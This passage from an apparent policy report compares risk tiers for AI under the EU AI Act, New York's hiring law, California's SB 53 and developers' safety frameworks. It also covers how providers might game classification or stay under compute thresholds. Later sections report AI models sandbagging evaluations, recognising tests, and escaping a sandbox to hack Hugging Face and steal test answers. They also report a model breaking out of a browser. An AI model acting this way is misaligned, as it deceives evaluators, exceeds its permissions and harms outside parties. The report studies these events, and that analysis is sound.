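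| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Flagging unusual marks in a teacher's grading |
| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim |

All four conditions are based on the reasoning that systems meeting them do not materially influence a decision. But the European Commission says in its draft that there is no separate test of how much risk a system poses. The conditions are therefore only a proxy for low risk. A system that meets one can be exempt although some risk remains, and a system that meets none is high-risk even if it is harmless.

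A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as people's performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Recording that an applicant is 34 is not necessarily profiling, but predicting from the applicant's career how long they would stay in the job is. The rule also applies to profiling of people other than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters who made them by evaluating their personal characteristics.

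The provider must write down its reasons for treating a system as exempt before selling it, show them to an authority on request and enter the system in an EU database. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that the system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system. Under the relevant provision, reproduced online in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Article 80*, an authority that finds the system is high-risk orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules by a deadline, and fines it if it doesn't. The authority must also fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

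These fines may not deter a small company. The maximum for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower for a small firm. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €30,000. Renda and colleagues estimated in a 2021 study for the Commission that setting up a quality management system, one of the high-risk duties, would cost a firm without one €193,000 to €330,000. Lawmakers have since simplified that duty for small firms, so the real figure may be lower. But if it is close to the estimate, the start-up would save money by misclassifying even if it were certain to be fined. An order to withdraw the product, or the loss of customers who check the database before they buy, would hurt it more.

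The duty to register also has a gap, because it applies to providers who accept that their system is on the Annex III list and then claim an exemption. A provider who concludes that its system is not on the list has nothing to document or register under this procedure. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) divides the ways of avoiding the Act's duties into staying outside its scope, qualifying for an exemption and falling into a lighter category. Of these, only claiming an Article 6(3) exemption produces an entry in the database.

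### One hiring tool, described in three ways

Suppose a company sells software that compares applicants' CVs with the job description, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and lists the highest scores first.

The company first calls the system a candidate-ranking tool. Such a tool is clearly high-risk because Annex III lists candidate evaluation, the score is a form of profiling, and the Commission's draft uses an almost identical tool as an example.

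The company's lawyer then suggests calling the software "decision support" and adds a line to the manual saying that a recruiter makes every final decision. The software is the same and stays in the same tier. Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot escape the high-risk tier simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. A recruiter with 400 applications and a ranked list will probably start at the top, and may fill the job before reaching the applicant in 200th place.

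The third description is "document organiser", a program that turns CVs into structured data before assessment begins. A program that did only this would be exempt. The draft gives the example of software that recognises information in CVs and stores it in a database that recruiters can search. But the company's product also produces a score, which the description omits, so relying on the description would misclassify the product. If the company removed the score and the ranking, the description would be accurate and the tier would change.

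The draft allows a similar judgment about other changes the company might make.

| Change | Result under the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| Call the score "relevance" instead of "suitability" | High-risk |
| Have a recruiter approve every rejection | High-risk |
| Split the CV reader and the scorer into two modules that work together | High-risk |
| Forbid ranking in the terms of service but demonstrate it on the website | High-risk |
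| Remove the score and ranking, and record only what each CV states | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it |
| Use it only on anonymised records of finished recruitment, to look for inconsistent decisions | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it |
| Sell it to jobseekers, who use it to rank vacancies for themselves | Not on the list, so no registration |

Applicants still face the same ranked list if the software gets a new name, a human signature, a second module or a disclaimer, but removing the score changes what the software does to them. Selling it to jobseekers changes who controls it, which determines its classification under the draft even though the matching code may be the same. That code would be high-risk again if an employment agency used it to recommend people for vacancies.

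### What the guidelines settle

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date, and the text it released in May is a consultation draft. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

The draft is still useful to an honest provider because it addresses several of the arguments that companies were most likely to try, including human sign-off, disclaimers and splitting a system into modules. The guidance on modules also covers AI agents that together carry out a high-risk task through linked actions. By the same logic, the boiler maker's two linked tanks would count as one tank.

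The draft is also unclear about when a CV search tool becomes high-risk. It exempts a searchable CV database, but not a tool that produces a shortlist of people who match a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for "forklift licence, five years' experience" also gets a list of matching people. The draft sets no clear limit on how much filtering or sorting a search function can do before its results count as a shortlist. A provider could reasonably classify such a function either way, and treating it as exempt is much cheaper.

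The draft's examples also depend on words such as "appreciably", "materially" and "meaningfully" to describe how far a system influences a decision. A court could reasonably apply these words after hearing evidence about how recruiters actually used a tool, but a provider has to apply them before the first sale, when no such evidence exists.

### How many systems are high-risk?

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes AI use, tested the proposal on 106 systems that companies use in functions such as marketing, production and human resources. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore be from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases involved employment, critical infrastructure or product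 safety.

That study is now mainly of historical interest because it used draft versions of the law, written before lawmakers had settled the four conditions in Article 6(3). appliedAI also selected the systems instead of drawing them at random, so the percentages describe its collection and not the market.

A later appliedAI study covered 628 German start-ups and classified 559 of them. Of those 559, 25.4%, or about 142, were high-risk. The other 69 start-ups could not be classified. If none of them were high-risk, the share among all 628 would be 22.6%, and if all of them were, it would be 33.6%.

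The unclassified share was 11%, compared with 40% in the earlier study, but this doesn't show that the final law is much clearer. One study counted systems and the other counted start-ups, which tend to have a simpler range of products than a large company's departments. Start-ups are a poor sample of the AI that people encounter, since a count of companies gives a firm with ten customers the same weight as one with ten million. No authority had ruled on any of these classifications, so how many were right is unknown.

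### Is the high-risk tier too wide?

Businesses argue that the high-risk tier is too broad. The share of start-ups in it, about a quarter, gives them some support because it is well above the Commission's original estimate, but the comparison is loose because that estimate concerned applications. A large tier is also not necessarily miscalibrated, since many start-ups may sell products for hiring, health or education, where a bad decision can do serious harm.

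A better argument is that the list puts a system in the high tier because of the kind of decision involved, largely regardless of how likely or serious the harm would be in the particular case. Ebers, whose paper had support from an industry association, criticises the Act's closed categories for this reason, and also objects that the Act does not weigh an AI system's risks against its benefits. Suppose a café chain uses a program to rank applicants for weekend work by the number of shifts they can do. Because the program ranks candidates, it is high-risk under the Commission's draft, just like one that predicts from video interviews who would make a good manager. The café's program could disadvantage people with children, but anyone can see how it works and correct it in minutes.

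The compliance cost per customer also depends on how many customers a provider has. If compliance costs €300,000, a provider with 1,000 customers can recover it by charging each an extra €300. A provider with ten customers would need to charge each an extra €30,000 and might abandon the product. The high tier could therefore favour large providers, much as the cost of risk models favoured large banks.

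The case for a broad tier is that small errors in hiring software can affect many people. An employer's unfair rejections affect only its own applicants, but a popular screening tool can reject the same person at hundreds of companies. The Commission adds that employers know far more than applicants about how they choose, so an applicant is unlikely to discover the error. This supports strict duties for widely used scoring tools, but it is a weaker reason to impose the same duties on a small employer such as a café.

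In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. They got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems.

### The 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

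The official reason for the delay was that providers did not yet have the support they needed. Technical standards explain in detail how to comply, and a provider that follows them can presume that it meets the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Many countries had also been slow to set up their enforcement authorities. These are good reasons for a delay, but they are unrelated to whether the right systems are in the high tier.

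Another provision creates an incentive to sell early. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly, and selling a single unit before that date exempts every later unit of the same design. A provider could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and go on selling it for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A similar allowance for older types of medical device kept metal-on-metal hips on the lighter American route for almost 40 years. Unlike hip implants, software is updated constantly, which should bring most AI systems under the rules sooner. But the provider will be the first to judge whether an update is significant.

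The law also narrowed the high-risk tier. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The law also takes machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and leaves the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Lawmakers thus accepted part of the argument that the tier was too wide, but mostly for AI in products, and they left the Annex III list of uses unchanged.

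Lawmakers rejected the most important proposed change to self-classification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that providers who exempt their own systems should no longer have to register them, though they would still have had to write down their reasons and produce them on request. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that this would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim exemptions they were not entitled to. An authority can request a document only if it knows the system exists. The FDA has the same problem with food ingredients that companies declare safe without telling it.

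Parliament and the member states kept the register but deleted two items from the form, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. Providers no longer have to briefly summarize why they consider a system not to be high-risk or list the countries where it is available. They must still describe the system's purpose and name the condition they rely on. An authority or researcher will be able to count how many hiring tools claim to perform "a preparatory task" and pick out the odd ones, but will not see the providers' reasoning.

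Those counts could also help correct the boundary. The Commission can add or change exemption conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that systems on the list pose no significant risk, and must delete a condition if such evidence shows this is needed to maintain protection. It must also review the list of uses every year. Few of the older regimes in this report began with such a procedure. The procedure will work only if someone collects the evidence, and a register that doesn't record reasons provides less of it.

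### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best evidence so far of what happens when users of AI classify themselves. Since July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a rejected applicant could use a low published ratio in a discrimination claim.

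The New York law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score a weight of 60% and a recruiter's rating 40% therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same tool with the weights reversed does not. Human involvement can thus take a tool outside the New York law, whereas the Commission's draft would keep the same tool in the high-risk tier.

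Each employer decides which side of this line it falls on and does not have to tell the city. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The study cannot show that the 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may use one but give it too little weight to be covered, or may be violating the law. The students could not tell which. If 10% of the 391 employers used a covered tool, about 39 needed an audit, and the 18 that posted one would represent a compliance rate of 46%. If 80% used one, the rate would be 6%. Some employers may also have posted an audit that the students did not find.

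The inability to calculate a compliance rate is a serious fault in the law. If a city cannot distinguish exempt employers from those ignoring the rule, it cannot tell whether the rule works. Requiring employers to publish a one-line statement, such as "we use no covered tool", would have solved much of the problem, because a false statement is easier to investigate than silence.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 cases of potential non-compliance. Since the companies were the same, the gap came from the city's method, which missed problems that other officials could find. The 17 cases are the auditors'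 judgments, not proven violations, and the 32 companies do not represent all employers.

The department otherwise relied mainly on complaints, and received only two in the law's first two years. When auditors called the city's general helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls. Even a perfect helpline would have had limited use, because applicants who receive no notice may not know that software was involved. The fines were also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

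European authorities will be able to impose larger fines and use a register of self-exempted systems to choose which ones to check. They will have to request a provider's file to find out why it considered its hiring tool exempt, and the register will not include providers that decided their tools fell outside the law's list of high-risk uses.

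## Tiers for the most capable AI models

A general-purpose AI model can draft a letter or search software for security flaws, so its intended purpose is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Lawmakers in the EU and California therefore sort such models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The leading developers also sort their own models by capability, under safety policies they write themselves. Outsiders can check training compute, as they can a bank's total assets, but both are only loosely related to danger. Developers' tests, like banks' own risk models, measure danger more directly, but the company running them is usually the one that a high result would hurt.

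### The compute thresholds

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to, and show how it estimated the figure, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of parameters and the size of its training data, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

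California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Its main duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to improve it. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

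6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Training on 15 trillion tokens leaves the model 10% below the EU threshold. The same model would reach that threshold at 16.7 trillion tokens and California's at 167 trillion. The extra 1.7 trillion tokens would probably improve the model only slightly, so a developer could avoid the EU's duties by stopping at 15 trillion and lose little performance.

### Abilities that add little to the count

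Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, often with little extra compute. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, mainly through reinforcement learning, using about 5% as much chip time as it had used to train V3. R1, released in January 2025, solved 80% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 39% for V3.

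The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 solved 23% of the same problems, although Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about ten times as much as DeepSeek used for R1. A mathematics score doesn't measure danger, but the comparison shows that training compute can be a poor guide to which models are more capable.

Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with about 7 billion parameters, which solved 56% of the competition problems, compared with 9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

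The Commission's July 2025 guidelines include most of these steps in the count. The table combines summaries by PPC Land and Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog.

| Step | Does its compute count in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data for training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Distillation from a larger model | Yes, along with the compute used to train the larger model |
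| More computing each time someone uses the model | No |

Counting these steps doesn't help much if they use little compute. R1 is at about a third of the threshold even with its reinforcement learning included. The small distilled model is below half the threshold even with all of R1's compute added to its own. Also, a company that distils a rival's model by collecting its answers may not know how much compute the rival used.

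The guidelines are even more lenient toward companies that modify another firm's model. Such a company generally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A company that repeated DeepSeek's 5% step on another firm's model would be far below that limit, however much the model improved.

Computing done while a model is in use doesn't count toward the EU threshold. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an OpenAI coding model on difficult security tasks and found that it was still producing new results after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). For a model with 100 billion parameters, generating that many tokens would take roughly 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the threshold. An attacker who lets a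 model work for days may therefore get much more out of it than its training compute suggests.

### The case for compute as a first filter

A large advantage of compute over other measures is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month at 40% of their top speed. A training run that size has to be planned, and the chip purchases and electricity bills leave records. Most universities and small companies never come close to the threshold, so it spares them from having to prove that their models are harmless.

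The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as an initial filter for models that need a closer look, and rely on other evidence to decide what safeguards those models need. This is a good defence against the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, because regulators can release them after a closer look. It doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, which might go unexamined unless the Commission hears about it another way.

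A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 would have taken about an eighth as much two years later. Llama 3.1 remains above the EU threshold even though newer models outperform it. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law. In California, a state agency recommends changes each year, but the legislature must enact them.

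Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes adjusting compute in roughly the way that risk weights adjust a bank's assets:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Scores for autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. Suppose the model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP works as an agent at thousands of companies and scores 0.9 for autonomy and 0.8 for reach. Its compute at risk is about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is confined to a laboratory and scores 0.2 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, its compute at risk is only 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Mehta would set a minimum score for reach so that a powerful model in a laboratory never counts as harmless.

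Safeguards would tighten gradually as recent values of this figure rose, so developers would have less reason to keep a model just below a threshold. An alarming test result could still tighten them at once. The weakness is that someone has to estimate autonomy and reach. German banks understated default risk most where doing so saved the most capital, and a developer that scored its own models would be similarly tempted to underestimate their risk.

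### Thresholds that developers write

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The policies cover dangers including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They don't depend on compute, but OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is about its legal duties, uses the compute thresholds in the law.

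OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. High models need safeguards against misuse before release, and Critical models also need safeguards during development.

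OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compare the scores with levels chosen in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as trials with outside experts, before it recommends whether to treat the model as High or Critical. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI brings in independent evaluators when it considers deeper testing necessary and feasible.

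At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the main decisions, and the board approves changes to the policy. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. All three companies therefore write their own thresholds, run most of the tests, decide the tier and can change the rules. By contrast, a German bank needed its supervisor's permission before its own risk model could affect its capital.

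The tests have weaknesses that measurements of weight or assets do not. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes any tier based on test results less reliable. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release. Refusals can also make a cautious model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI counts a refusal to answer a dangerous biology question as a success.

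### How the thresholds have changed

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. It dropped the "low" and "medium" tiers, which it said had played no part in its decisions. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, because the harm did not fit its definition of severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and seemed to need society-wide solutions. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

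The same revision lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards would then prevent less harm, because attackers could use the other model. It would have to announce the change, find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level, but the least careful developer can still influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

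Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The third version drops the general commitment to pause on its own, and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also began publishing regular risk reports, which give outsiders more information.

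These revisions don't show that either company was trying to escape a duty. A policy written before the models it covers exist will need correcting, and some corrections will make it less strict. But an AI developer can loosen its own policy without anyone else's agreement, whereas a bank that wants a lower risk weight must persuade somebody else to change the rule.

### Higher tiers as a precaution

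Developers have also placed models in a higher tier than their evidence strictly required. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. For a similar reason, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology two months later.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI placed in its High tier for cybersecurity. It reached the level OpenAI had set in advance on all three of the company's main tests, and completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But the simulated networks had no defenders to notice and respond, and the model failed every challenge in a harder set run by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in the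 High tier, but placed it there because it could not rule this out.

If the model was below the threshold, its users were restricted unnecessarily. OpenAI's monitoring system flags risky requests and can send some users to a weaker model. On a test set of deliberately difficult examples, only 37% of the prompts it flagged were high-risk or harmful. The share may differ on ordinary traffic, but some of the people the system stops will be security staff trying to protect their own systems.

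These cases are evidence against the prediction that a firm always chooses the lighter tier when that saves money. Reputation and fear of a disaster evidently matter too. OpenAI had also spent months building safeguards against misuse, and because they were ready, it could put GPT-5.3-Codex in the higher tier and still release it. The argument that followed was about a different safeguard, which was not ready.

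### The dispute under California law

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them from misleading people about their compliance. They may change the framework if they publish their reasons.

OpenAI's framework required the company to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, before using a model with High cyber ability on a large scale internally. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and so had broken the law, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

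OpenAI replied that the duty applies only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the framework, those words appear in the table column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI's interpretation makes practical sense, because a model that cannot work alone for long is less able to sabotage anything, but the critics' interpretation fits the text better. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous in the document it published with the model, and promised to clarify the wording.

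Even on OpenAI's interpretation, the company had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the opinions of its own experts. It also reported that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous cyber abilities because it could not rule them out, but it did not make the same assumption about autonomy, despite similar uncertainty. It monitored the model's use inside the company only retrospectively, and acknowledged that this would not have met the framework's standard.

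The California attorney general, who enforces the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation. A fine could reach $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The law still improves on a purely voluntary policy, because a public official can now demand an explanation. But it holds developers only to the promises they chose to make. As Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project pointed out, OpenAI could have changed its framework before the release.

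In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. It kept the older Preparedness Framework as its broader policy, which includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach, but California may now find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

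### The first Critical model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a locked-down test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the security test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable unreleased model.

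In a second Fortune article that month, Nolan reported that several experts argued the unreleased model looked Critical. OpenAI did not say whether it was, only that it was conducting a review. Johnston thought the model had crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but noted one possible defence. The first condition for Critical mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and the models may not have exploited the most serious kind. That defence does not cover the second condition, which requires only a new strategy against a well-defended target. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the strategy was new or the target well defended, and the framework defines neither term precisely.

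The breach also weakened OpenAI's position in the earlier dispute. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, so they seemed to have long-range autonomy. OpenAI itself says that such autonomy makes safeguards against misalignment compulsory.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. It tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. Astra then got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Astra also broke out of a well-defended web browser and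 took control of the computer running it. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, with restricted access to its most advanced security abilities.

The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that tier. Astra reached it before the update, so developers settled what the highest tier required while a model was already in it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the rewriting was under way, and in late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

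The tier still had consequences. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). But smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. Whether these measures amounted to the promised halt depends on when the safeguards became adequate, which OpenAI itself judged.

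OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rests partly on a test modelled on the breach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of trials and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about one kind of misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how Astra would behave in situations OpenAI did not think to test.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

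The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research may be the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without its models. A security test, by contrast, can show a capability directly by producing a working attack.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reviewed Anthropic's first risk report in the spring of 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI fully automated it. It also doubted survey evidence, because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their own work.

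Anthropic's second report, in August, kept the risk from automated research at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, notes that Anthropic expressed less confidence in this rating than before, because its models had become too capable for the best tests. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. Yet the company did not believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

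The August report also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic uses to guard against chemical and biological misuse. A model can be in the right tier without getting all the protection its tier is meant to provide, much as American hip implants were in Class III for decades without needing premarket approval.
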